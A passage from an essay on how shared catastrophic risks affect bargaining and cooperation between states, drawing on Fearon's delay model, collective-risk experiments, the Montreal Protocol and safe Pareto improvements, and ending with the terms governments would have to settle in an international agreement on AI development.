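A greater shared danger still brings agreement sooner. With deals that give A either 0.7 or 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.05, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of 8 years if each side loses 0.2 a year without an agreement, and 3.1 years if each loses 1 a year. The better deal is worth the same in both cases, but with the larger loss, each year of holding out leaves a side 1.3 worse off than conceding, instead of 0.5.

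The same thing happens when neither side knows how much the other is losing. If we double the losses in Fearon's private-information example, to between 2 and 4 a year, a state in the middle of the range holds out for about 2 years instead of 4.

A greater danger can also make a deal easier to keep. If cheating still brings 5 a year, raising the yearly loss from 0.2 to 1 increases the longest detection lag at which both deals hold from 2.0 to 4.9 years. But a government that ends cooperation to punish a cheat also brings the danger back on itself, so it may prefer to forgive. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, notes that enforcement of global public goods is generally weak, even with repeated dealings, if the parties can renegotiate their punishments.

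Both effects depend on leaders taking the danger into account while they negotiate. A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 1 a year, but in most years nothing happens. Leaders who count only the losses they have already suffered will bargain as if the expected loss were zero, which makes the expected delay 13 years.

### What the delay costs

The catastrophe may happen before the parties agree. With an expected delay of 8 years, agreement comes at an average rate of 0.125 a year. If the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it comes before the agreement is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.125), or about 7 per cent. With an expected delay of 3.1 years, the chance is about 3 per cent.

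The yearly loss can be larger either because the catastrophe would be worse or because it is more likely. The difference matters a good deal:

| | Yearly chance | Loss to each side | Expected loss per year | Expected delay | Chance it comes before agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 8 years | 7% |
| Worse catastrophe | 1% | 100 | 1 | 3.1 years | 3% |
| More likely catastrophe | 5% | 20 | 1 | 3.1 years | 13% |

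A more likely catastrophe speeds up the talks as much as a worse one does, but it is also nearly twice as likely as in the starting case to happen before the parties agree. If the catastrophe is worse but no more likely, quicker agreement lowers that chance, but the loss grows by more, so the damage each side can expect before an agreement still doubles, from about 1.5 to 3. Quicker agreement may therefore not leave anyone safer than they would have been with the smaller danger.

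These figures are illustrative and assume that neither side concedes at the start, that the risk stays fixed during the talks, and that an agreement removes it completely. In practice, governments may take their own precautions while they negotiate, or a new technology may increase the danger. *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that most models also hold perceived risk constant, although it is likely to change as countries' policies do.

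### A game with a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested how people respond to a shared danger by putting students in groups of six and giving each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the group had paid in at least €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

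| Chance of losing the rest | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

More groups succeeded when the risk was higher, but this comparison mostly tests the second step of the argument, whether a deal is worth having. At 10 per cent risk, players did better to keep their money, so the groups that failed lost nothing on average. At 50 per cent, paying a fair share brought no more on average than paying nothing. The evidence against the third step comes from the groups at 90 per cent, half of which failed even though each player could expect five times as much from success as from inaction.

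Barrett blamed these failures on the rule against talking. He considered a treaty the six players could sign, under which each would pay €20. If one player stayed out, the other five could pay €16.80 each, or €84 in total, and leave the outsider to choose whether to pay the last €36. The outsider would do no worse by paying, since keeping €4 for certain is worth as much on average as a 10 per cent chance of keeping €40. Barrett concluded that "nature herself enforces an agreement", because nobody would want to stay out and end with €4 while the members kept €23.20 each.

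This is the best version of the argument from shared danger, and it shows that fear can solve the enforcement problem. It leaves out the bargaining problem, because Barrett's players are identical and equal shares are the obvious terms. His result also depends on who can commit first, so the danger alone does not determine who pays. He assumes that the members can bind themselves to pay €84 in total and no more. If the outsider could bind itself to pay nothing, the other five would do better to pay €24 each and keep €16 than to miss the target and expect €4. The group would still reach the target, and the outsider would keep all €40.

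Some players exploit others' willingness to make up a shortfall to avoid a shared loss. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players and had them play three games of ten rounds. In one version, each country elected a representative to decide for it, and the players tended to elect selfish ones. These representatives paid less than their share, but enough that the fairer players would rather make up the difference than miss the target. Everyone gained from avoiding the loss, but the countries with selfish representatives gained most.

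A state can also press for better terms by threatening to make the danger worse, as Indonesia did when it withheld its flu samples. This may bring a quicker settlement. But if the threat wins better terms, other states learn that they can gain by creating a danger, so the danger may grow over several negotiations.

### When some have less to fear

So far, both sides have had the same yearly loss. If B's rises to 1 while A's stays at 0.2, the expected delay is 4.4 years, so a greater danger to only one side still speeds up agreement. But in this version of the model, A concedes at more than twice B's rate, although A has less to lose. Each side has to concede just often enough to keep the other willing to wait, and B loses more by waiting, so A has to concede more often. Governments seem unlikely to behave like this. Fearon's private-information model, in which the state with the smaller loss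 holds out longer, is more plausible here.

If A and B could divide the benefit however they liked, the Nash bargaining solution would give A 0.9 and B 0.1. If their losses were equal, it would give each half. A low-lying island state in climate talks is in B's position. It badly needs an agreement, but that gives a large emitter no reason to offer it better terms.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied inequality by having 240 students play Milinski's game with a 50 per cent risk. A computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three "poor" players, leaving them with €28, and nothing from three "rich" players, who kept their €40.

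The players then had to decide whether those earlier payments counted. If everyone paid €2 a round from then on, the rich would end with €26 and the poor with €14, which was no more than the poor could expect if nobody paid. If the rich paid about €3 a round and the poor about €1, everyone would end with about €20. Both rules sound fair, but the first favours the rich and the second the poor. After the game, 90 per cent of the poor but only 62 per cent of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

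Five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal ones did. With so few groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about one time in six. How the players divided the payments is stronger evidence. In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players each paid about €20 over the game. In those that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups also paid more in the first round they controlled, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups.

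Communication helped a great deal. When players could twice make non-binding announcements of what they meant to pay, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal ones succeeded. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects, though this had no effect on determined free riders.

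Later experiments suggest that inequality can have a different effect when failure is more costly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a repeat of the 90 per cent game in which players in some groups started with sums ranging from €20 to €60. Poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer ones, in some cases twice as large. In *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, the poor again paid a larger share, and the payments players judged fair would not have reached the target.

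A plausible reason is that the poor in Tavoni's game had little to lose by refusing. At a 50 per cent risk, they could expect to end up with as much if the group failed as if everyone paid equally, whereas at 90 per cent they would probably lose everything if it failed. If this is right, a greater danger helps a group reach agreement partly by making its poorer members accept worse terms. The experiments used different people and sums of money, so the comparison is only suggestive.

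Governments that face the same danger may also bargain differently because they disagree about how likely it is. If a catastrophe would cause each side a loss of 100 units, a government that puts its yearly chance at 1 per cent expects to lose 1 unit a year, while one that puts it at 0.2 per cent expects to lose only 0.2. The second is in a stronger bargaining position, even if its estimate is wrong, because it expects to lose less without an agreement. Better evidence could bring the estimates closer together, but a government that is privately worried has a reason to understate its concern to get better terms.

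Alarming but inconclusive news can make agreement harder. If the highest possible loss in Fearon's private-information example rises from 2 a year to 4, most states in the range give in sooner, but a state that still loses only 1.25 a year holds out for about 13 years instead of 9. Its rival now thinks the state may be losing much more than it is, so the state must wait longer to prove otherwise.

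Losses to future people affect the talks only as much as today's leaders care about those people. Suppose that each country loses 1 for each year without an agreement, but 0.8 of this loss falls on people not yet born. Governments that ignore those people will bargain as if the loss were 0.2, and the expected delay rises from 3.1 years back to 8.

In a version of the game described in Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, groups that reached the target earned a bonus of €45 per player. Fewer groups succeeded when they had to wait seven weeks for the money than when they got it the next day. None succeeded when the experimenters would instead spend it on planting oak trees, which would mostly benefit later generations. Players may have preferred cash to trees, so this result does not isolate their concern for future people. But governments face the same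 choice when they decide whether to pay now for benefits that others will receive.

### When nobody knows where the line is

The groups in these games knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when groups don't know the amount. They put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip earned 5 cents for each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15.

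In some groups, the players knew that they needed 150 chips to avoid the disaster. The obvious plan was for each to buy 15, and a player who then bought one fewer would save €1 but lose €15. In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel chose it after everyone had bought their chips. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. Each player also received 5 cents for every chip bought, so a €1 chip was worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. These players faced the Prisoner's Dilemma again, although the disaster would still cost each of them €15.

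Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, including all ten that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. None of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold avoided it. On average, these groups proposed to buy about 166 chips but bought fewer than 80.

The players in these groups were identical and could all see what an equal share was, so this was a failure of enforcement more than of bargaining. It limits Barrett's argument that the threat of disaster can enforce an agreement, because the threat works only if a government expects that holding back would cause the disaster. Most catastrophic risks have no known threshold that would create this expectation. For example, nobody knows how many badly guarded nuclear sites are too many.

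Other experiments gave broadly the same result. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that groups did worst when they did not even know the odds. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, behaviour changed sharply at the level of uncertainty that theory had predicted. Groups often succeeded below that level and almost always failed above it.

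Early warnings might therefore help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a 2025 experiment, put 240 participants in groups of six that faced a 90 per cent loss. A warning that narrowed the threshold to within 10 per cent of its true value improved cooperation, though not reliably, while one that narrowed it to within 30 per cent did not improve it. A government may need a fairly precise forecast before fear of the threshold does much to stop it from free-riding.

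### From students to governments

*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, credits games like these with improving our understanding of cooperation by simplifying the conflict between individual and shared interests. That simplification also makes it risky to apply the games' success rates to states. Unlike a student in Milinski's game, who risked €40 of the experimenters' money at known odds and answered to nobody, a government risks other people's lives, has to guess the odds, and needs the support of ministries and voters.

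Some of these differences favour governments, which have years to talk, can sign binding treaties, and can employ experts to work out what everyone stands to lose. Milinski's groups could not communicate, so the failure of half of them is weak evidence about treaty negotiations. The results from Tavoni and colleagues are more relevant, because four of ten unequal groups failed even after players had announced what they would pay.

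None of these games measures how long it takes to agree on terms. In Milinski's game, the players could wait at most five rounds, because after that even the largest payments could not reach €120. They lost nothing by waiting until then, whereas in Fearon's model each side keeps losing for as long as it holds out. Fearon's prediction that larger losses shorten the wait therefore still rests on the model and on historical cases.

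Two recent studies examined whether dangers outside a cooperation game affect how people play it. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* compares an experiment from before Covid-19 with an exact repeat during the pandemic's first wave. Participants played one round a day for 28 days, with a 60 or 90 per cent risk of losing their money if their group missed its target. Contributions and success rates were much the same in both periods. Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, added an unrelated risk to a similar game and found that groups still paid slightly more than the target on average. Players could not reduce these outside dangers by contributing, so the results are evidence only against the idea that a general sense of threat makes people more, or less, cooperative.

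## Ways to settle the terms, and what each does to compliance

When governments cannot agree on how to share a burden, negotiators can change what the agreement offers, how long it lasts or who has to accept it. These changes also affect whether governments keep the agreement, because their temptation to cheat depends partly on what they get by complying.

### Side payments

A side payment can win over a government that would lose from the best joint plan. The United States paid for guarding at Russian sites for this reason. The two sides may still disagree over the price.

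The effect of a side payment on compliance depends on when it is made. Suppose a plan would leave A with 5 and B with −1, and A agrees to pay B 3, so that each ends with 2. If A pays in advance, B does better to keep the money and do nothing, because it then has 3 instead of 2. If A pays only after inspectors have confirmed that B did its part, B has no reason to shirk, but A is tempted not to pay. Paying in instalments, as in Oye's oil example, limits both temptations.

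### When states misstate their vulnerability

Compensation can fail even when there is plenty of money, because the payer may not know who needs it. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) analysed a case in which cooperation itself weakens a state's bargaining position. A country that rebuilds its industry around a partner's market will suffer if the partner later ends the deal, so the partner can demand better terms by threatening to end it. The country's own government knows best how badly the country would suffer.

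In the model, two states choose between a shallow agreement and a deep one that is worth more but makes them dependent on each other. Suppose the shallow agreement is worth 0.5 to each state and the deep one is worth 2 in total. Once deep cooperation has begun, a breakdown would cost a vulnerable state 4 and a resilient one 1. Each state learns whether the other is vulnerable or resilient only after both have committed, and they then bargain over how to divide the 2. Under the Nash bargaining rule, a vulnerable state paired with a resilient one ends with −0.5 and its partner with 2.5. If the resilient state paid 1.5 in compensation, each would end with 1, twice what the shallow agreement offers.

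To decide who should be paid, the states have to say which kind they are. If both say the same thing, neither pays. A resilient state then faces these payoffs:

| Its partner is | It tells the truth | It claims to be vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1, after paying 1.5 | 2.5, because it avoids paying |
| Resilient | 1, with no payment | 2.5, because its partner pays it 1.5 |

A resilient state gains 1.5 by claiming to be vulnerable, whichever partner it faces. Since every resilient state would therefore make this claim, a state that really is vulnerable cannot count on compensation. The two states settle for the shallow agreement, although the deep one would have produced enough to cover everyone's losses.

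Talks can even prevent deep cooperation. Without them, a vulnerable state might risk deep cooperation if it thought most partners were equally vulnerable. In Urpelainen's model, talks that get states to reveal their positions rule out deep cooperation between unequal partners. This result qualifies Fearon's view that international institutions help bargaining by reducing uncertainty.

A state could prove its vulnerability by taking on a burden that only a vulnerable state could bear, but Urpelainen doubted such signals are common, since resilient states can usually bear burdens more easily. Governments could also let an international organisation carry out the policy, so that neither partner could use it as leverage. That may work for pooled foreign aid, but not for policies that only national governments can carry out.

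Urpelainen's cases support the fear of dependence better than they support the claim about lying. From 1983 to 1985, France and West Germany tried to agree on a joint fighter aircraft. France wanted a large side payment for accepting West Germany as an equal, partly because it feared that German firms would learn enough to compete with it in export markets. In the 1988 trade agreement between Canada and the United States, Canada made most of the concessions although it was the more dependent partner. Urpelainen's model can produce this result, because the vulnerable state sometimes has to compensate the resilient one for being honest, but a simpler explanation is that Canada needed the agreement more.

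### Linking issues

Sometimes the parties cannot pay each other, or cannot divide what they are arguing about without ruining it. A blend of two technical standards, for instance, may suit neither country. In an example from *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009), a whole prize is worth 1 and half of it only a quarter, so both sides would rather toss a coin for it than split it. Urpelainen interprets arbitration between states as a lottery of this kind. One of his cases is the Hanish Islands in the Red Sea, which Eritrea and Yemen fought over in 1995 before letting a tribunal decide. The tribunal gave Yemen most of what it wanted. A lottery leaves the loser with a strong reason to go back on the deal, and Urpelainen suggests that states make the proceedings public to discourage this.

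Linking two issues can give each side a win without a lottery. If A's security standard prevails and B hosts the inspectorate, neither side has to accept a poor compromise on either issue. Linkage can also help deter cheating. Suppose A would gain 2 by breaking one agreement and lose 1.5 in future cooperation, and would gain 1 by breaking a second agreement and lose 3. If the agreements are separate, A breaks the first. If a breach of either ends both, A's best way to cheat is to break both at once, but it would then gain 3 and lose 4.5, so it keeps both.

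The same link can destroy an agreement that would have lasted on its own. If A valued future cooperation under the second agreement at only 1.2, it would still keep that agreement if it stood alone. Once the two are linked, breaking both would gain A 3 and lose it 2.7. Linked talks carry a similar risk, as when at COP31 the provisions on adaptation money failed along with those on fossil fuels. Urpelainen found that linkage cannot leave either party worse off in talks between two states, but in larger groups some states may trade favours at another's expense. A unanimity rule prevents this but gives every state a veto.

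### A formula for each state's share

A formula replaces many disputes over individual shares with one dispute over a rule. The UN divides its regular budget by a scale of assessments that starts from each member's share of world income, gives discounts to poor or heavily indebted countries, and caps any member's share at 22 per cent. Governments review the scale every three years and do not have to negotiate their shares in between. The scale is easier to apply because governments already publish their national income, whereas Burford's formula for nuclear risk depends on probabilities that nobody can observe.

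A formula sets what each country owes, so, unlike a shared climate-finance goal, it also lets everyone see who has failed to pay. A UN member that owes two years' dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly. But a formula doesn't reduce the money a country saves by not paying, and a large payer can use its arrears to bargain. In the 1990s the United States withheld part of its dues, and Congress made payment conditional on a smaller American share. In December 2000 the other members agreed to lower the ceiling on any one member's share from 25 to 22 per cent. The media owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the resulting gap in the next year's budget.

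Kass, Fatas and colleagues (2014), in *The UN in the lab*, tested how a fixed share of costs affects behaviour once it is in force. Pairs of students played governments facing terrorism. Each player could choose prevention, defence or neither. Prevention, such as destroying a training camp, protected both countries at that player's expense. Defence, such as fortifying embassies, protected the player's own country and made the other a likelier target.

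Each player earned 9 tokens if both chose prevention and 5 if both chose defence. A player who defended while the other prevented earned 13 and left the other with 1. In three versions of the game, an institution charged a preventing player's partner one sixth, one third or one half of the 6 tokens that prevention cost, whatever the partner had chosen. Defence remained the best choice for a selfish player in every version, but sharing the cost made it less tempting.

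The 142 students played 20 rounds with the same partner, then one round with a new partner for ten times the money.

| Share of cost charged to partner | Gain from switching to defence when the partner prevents | Prevention choices, rounds 1–20 | Prevention choices, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 56% | 26% |
| One sixth | 3 | 54% | 11% |
| One third | 2 | 72% | 39% |
| One half | 1 | 89% | 69% |

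Charging one sixth did not help. Charging one third helped during the first 20 rounds, but in the final round the difference from no sharing could have been due to chance. Only an equal split had a strong effect throughout. Half is also the obvious fair share between identical players, so the students may have responded to the split's fairness as well as to the smaller temptation.

The experimenters set the share and took it even from players who had done nothing to help. Governments would have to agree on the share and then pay it. The experiment is good evidence that generous cost-sharing can reduce free-riding when someone can collect the money, but it leaves out the bargaining over the share. In earlier experiments that Kass and colleagues review, players could offer each other binding payments for cooperating, which also increased cooperation.

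### Short terms and renegotiation

Governments have less reason to hold out over terms that will soon expire. In Fearon's example, securing the better of two permanent deals was worth 4. If the deal lasted five years and the next talks started afresh, securing the better one would be worth about 1.6.

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, gave a different reason for short terms. In her model, governments may not know who will gain most from an agreement until they have tried it, and a limited term lets them renegotiate once they know. The more uncertain they are about how the gains will be divided, the more likely they are to want a limited term. Renegotiation is less useful if results vary a lot from year to year for other reasons, because a government cannot easily tell bad terms from bad luck. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*,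 likewise argue that governments reopen investment treaties when they learn what their commitments involve.

A limited term helped governments agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to be permanent, while Italy, West Germany and others did not want to give up nuclear weapons permanently under untested rules. Governments compromised on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide on an extension. In 1995 that conference made the treaty permanent, and states without nuclear weapons could no longer withhold renewal to press for disarmament.

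A review date can improve compliance, because a government that dislikes its terms may wait for the review instead of breaking them. But if it doubts that the others will renew the deal, then as the review approaches it has less future cooperation to lose by breaking the terms. The first deal may also become the starting point for the next, in which case governments will fight over it almost as hard as over a permanent one.

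States can also disagree about how long an agreement should last. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up when it accepts rules that make an agreement harder to leave. A declining state wants such rules because they help preserve terms it could not get later. Elections also create uncertainty. According to *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018), the prospect of a new government can help talks under some conditions and make them fail under others.

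### Small groups that start alone

A few willing governments can often agree faster than all governments together, so Oye recommended smaller groups and Hale thought willing governments should go first. Critics reply that governments that start early write the rules for everyone else.

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains how a small group can draw in states that would have preferred no agreement at all. Suppose state C gets a payoff of 3 while nobody cooperates. After A and B sign a pact, C gets 1 if it stays out and 2 if it joins. C joins, although it is worse off than before, because A and B have removed the option it liked best. One of Gruber's examples is Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada already had one. Wide membership therefore doesn't prove that a pact benefits every member.

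C will comply as long as it would be worse off outside the pact. But it has no other reason to support the pact, and may try to change the terms or leave if it finds another partner. A state that loses nothing by staying out need not comply at all.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers evidence both for and against letting a small group of countries set the terms. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporting countries began meeting in London, and within about three years a somewhat larger group had agreed on export guidelines. A worldwide treaty would probably have taken much longer. Many developing countries had no part in writing the guidelines and regarded the group as a cartel.

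The rules also had a gap that smugglers could use. In the early 2000s, a factory in Malaysia, which was not a member, made centrifuge parts for Libya's secret weapons programme, on an order from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports until 2010. There is little sign that its government was protesting against unfair rules, so the case is better evidence that small groups leave gaps than that exclusion causes defiance. Such gaps are serious in nuclear security, which is close to a weakest-link good.

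### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, began with a fairly small group, which then offered outsiders better terms. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 governments and the European Community signed the protocol and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop using them, by 1996 in rich countries.

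The treaty used three devices to bring in other countries and keep them in:

- **Trade restrictions.** Members stopped importing CFCs from outsiders in 1990, and later restricted exports to them and trade in products containing CFCs.
- **Grace periods.** Developing countries that used little of the chemicals per person had ten more years to comply with each limit.
- **A fund.** In 1990 rich countries agreed to pay the extra costs that developing countries would face, with up to $240 million for the first three years.

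China and India had stayed out, and both expected to need far more refrigerators. Meeting that need could have undone much of the other countries' work, so China and India could insist on help. Of the first $240 million, $80 million was reserved for them if they joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty also settled who pays and who controls the money. Rich countries contribute according to the UN scale, and rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The fund pays only for agreed extra costs, which makes it harder to exaggerate vulnerability, since engineers can check what it costs to convert a refrigerator factory. Before each funding round, the parties have an expert panel estimate the total need, as in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*. Rich countries have paid in more than $4 billion since 1991.

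The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made staying out less attractive as membership grew. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 4 units, and staying out costs it 1 unit in lost trade for every ten members. With 20 members it does better to stay out, but with more than 40 it does better to join. Almost every country joined, so members did not have to restrict trade with many others for long.

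The treaty now has 198 parties, and KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering. Vietnam, which received aid, has stopped using CFCs, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026).

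Governments also responded to violations. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline, other governments restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay to close the factories that made them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising although production had officially ended. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

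Several conditions that made the Montreal Protocol possible are rare. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them could expect to profit from substitutes. American officials calculated that the United States would gain far more than it paid even if it acted alone, so it had little temptation to free-ride. Members could restrict trade in the goods that caused the harm, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. The protocol's fund needed billions of dollars rather than the trillions that replacing fossil fuels will require.

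A badly guarded plutonium store offers few of these advantages. Its owner may sell nothing that depends on the plutonium, and no instrument in another country can measure how alert the guards are. Negotiators could still copy the fund's method of paying for verified costs, or its equal voting between payers and recipients.

Since 2016 the parties have also used the treaty to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The terms are harder to settle this time. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. That is 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for the previous three years. The expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, allAfrica reported during the talks.

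Cheating may also be harder to control. Measured emissions of one gas, HFC-23, do not match what governments report, and KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* describes illegal and mislabelled refrigerants on sale across Africa. Poorer countries will struggle more to police this trade if there is less money for licensing and customs training.

### Commitments that depend on others

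A government can promise to do its part only if others do theirs, which removes the fear of contributing alone. Many treaties do this by taking effect only after enough states have ratified. If each of those states is necessary, none can stay out and still enjoy the result. But the condition does not settle the terms, and it gives more bargaining power to any state the others still need. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only once rich countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified. After the United States rejected it, the treaty could not reach that level without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

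Conditional promises can also clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two people, A and B, send AI assistants to agree on a time for a meeting. Of the three possible times, the first is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant is a computer program that can read the other's code before it chooses.

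A program might be written to demand its owner's favourite time unless the other program will certainly never give way. If A expects B to send such a program, A should send one that never gives way. B may reason the same way, and then they don't meet. Both programs work as intended, so the failure comes from what each side expected of the other.

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a rule that applies only when the two choices clash. If both programs have the rule, they switch to the third time and each owner gets 1 instead of 0. A loses nothing by adding the rule, as long as B's program does not bargain harder against programs that have it.

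### Safe Pareto improvements

The rule for clashing programs is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off however the bargaining ends. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each side can hold firm or yield, and if both hold firm, the result is disaster. B can also give up everything, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose this, since yielding always gives it more, but the combined total of 8 is higher than in any other outcome.

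Before they bargain, A and B sign a binding agreement about what will follow from each result:

| How the bargaining ends | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold firm | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A holds firm, B yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A yields, B holds firm | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A holds firm and B yields, for instance, B gives up everything and A pays B 3 of the 8. If both hold firm, a lottery gives them either the original disaster or 3 each, for an average of −2.

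They could avoid this by agreeing on an equal split, but each may expect to win and get 5, or at least have a reason to claim so. The agreement does not require them to settle who would have won. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so holding firm is attractive in the same circumstances as before. If the parties therefore bargain as they would have without the agreement, no result is worse for either of them, and most are better.

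The example assumes that both sides know all the payoffs, that they can transfer gains to each other, and that the new payoffs do not change how they bargain. The last assumption seems doubtful for governments, since ministers who would never risk a disaster of −9 might risk one of −2. There must also be some unused gain to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements possible much more often.

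Enforcement is the greatest difficulty. Once B has given up everything, A can keep all 8 unless something forces it to pay B. Two programs that can read each other's code may be able to prevent this in advance, but governments would need an outside party to hold the money.

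## International agreements on AI risk

Writers on artificial intelligence usually describe the obstacle to safe development as a race. Each developer would like to test its systems thoroughly but fears that a rival will skip the tests and release first, so they all test too little. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and it suggests that an agreement mainly needs good inspectors. But governments would also have to settle when a limit starts and whom it binds, and those terms could decide which country leads in AI for years.

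### The race as a dilemma

Most companies have good reasons to sell safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones and injured people sue. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these pressures are weaker in AI, where buyers cannot easily judge a complex model and some of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Testing also delays release, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to release gains a lasting lead.

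Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 10. If they release together, they split it equally. If only one skips testing, it releases early and takes 8, leaving 2 for the other. Each company that skips testing also causes accidents that cost each of them 2.

| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A skips tests** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gains 1 by skipping testing, whatever the other does, so both skip it and end with 1 instead of 5. This result depends on how much being first is worth. If the early company took only 6 of the 10, it would end with 4 after the accidents, and both companies would do better by testing.

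Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they were analysing a pessimistic case, since companies that enter a market late can copy the leader and often do better. They also doubted that the race will end. Developers may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, so they would deal with each other repeatedly and could respond when others defect. In their analysis, cooperation is easier when developers trust each other, when all of them would gain a lot from it, and when all of them would be harmed if everyone defected. It is also easier when a developer that cooperates would lose little if others defected, and would gain little by defecting itself.

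Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also started from a social dilemma but was much more pessimistic. He compared AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in eight respects, including how easily others can verify restraint and how easily newcomers can enter, and concluded that AI was harder to control in all of them. His paper is a preliminary draft, and his main empirical test is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That is weak evidence about peacetime agreements, because countries at war have much less reason to limit the weapons they are using against each other.

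Both papers treat restraint as a yes-or-no choice. Askell and colleagues noted that responsible development comes in degrees but treated it as all or nothing for simplicity, and Dasdan made a binary choice one of the defining conditions of his dilemma. In practice, somebody has to choose how much restraint to require, and the choice can favor some parties. For example, a rule requiring a year of tests suits a company with a large testing staff better than one without. Neither the five conditions for cooperation nor Dasdan's eight comparisons cover how the parties would divide the gains from restraint.

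Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, came closer to describing distributive conflict. He imagined two nations that could build a powerful AI system together but would have to decide whose wishes it served when they disagreed. If they found this too hard to negotiate, they might instead build competing systems under time pressure. This would look like a race, but it would have started because the nations failed to agree on terms, not because they were tempted to cheat.

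### The terms governments would have to settle

A treaty that limited AI would raise several separate disputes, and perfect monitoring would settle only some of them.

| Term | What governments could disagree about | Would perfect monitoring settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Whether the limit applies now or after others catch up | No |
| Scope | Training, release or use; how large a system; military exemptions | No |
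| Inspection | Who enters whose data centres, and what they may learn | Only if inspectors learned nothing else |
| Chips and models | What the leader must sell or share | Only where the seller fears hidden misuse |
| Gains | Who receives money or services from advanced AI | No, though it would make promised payments safer |

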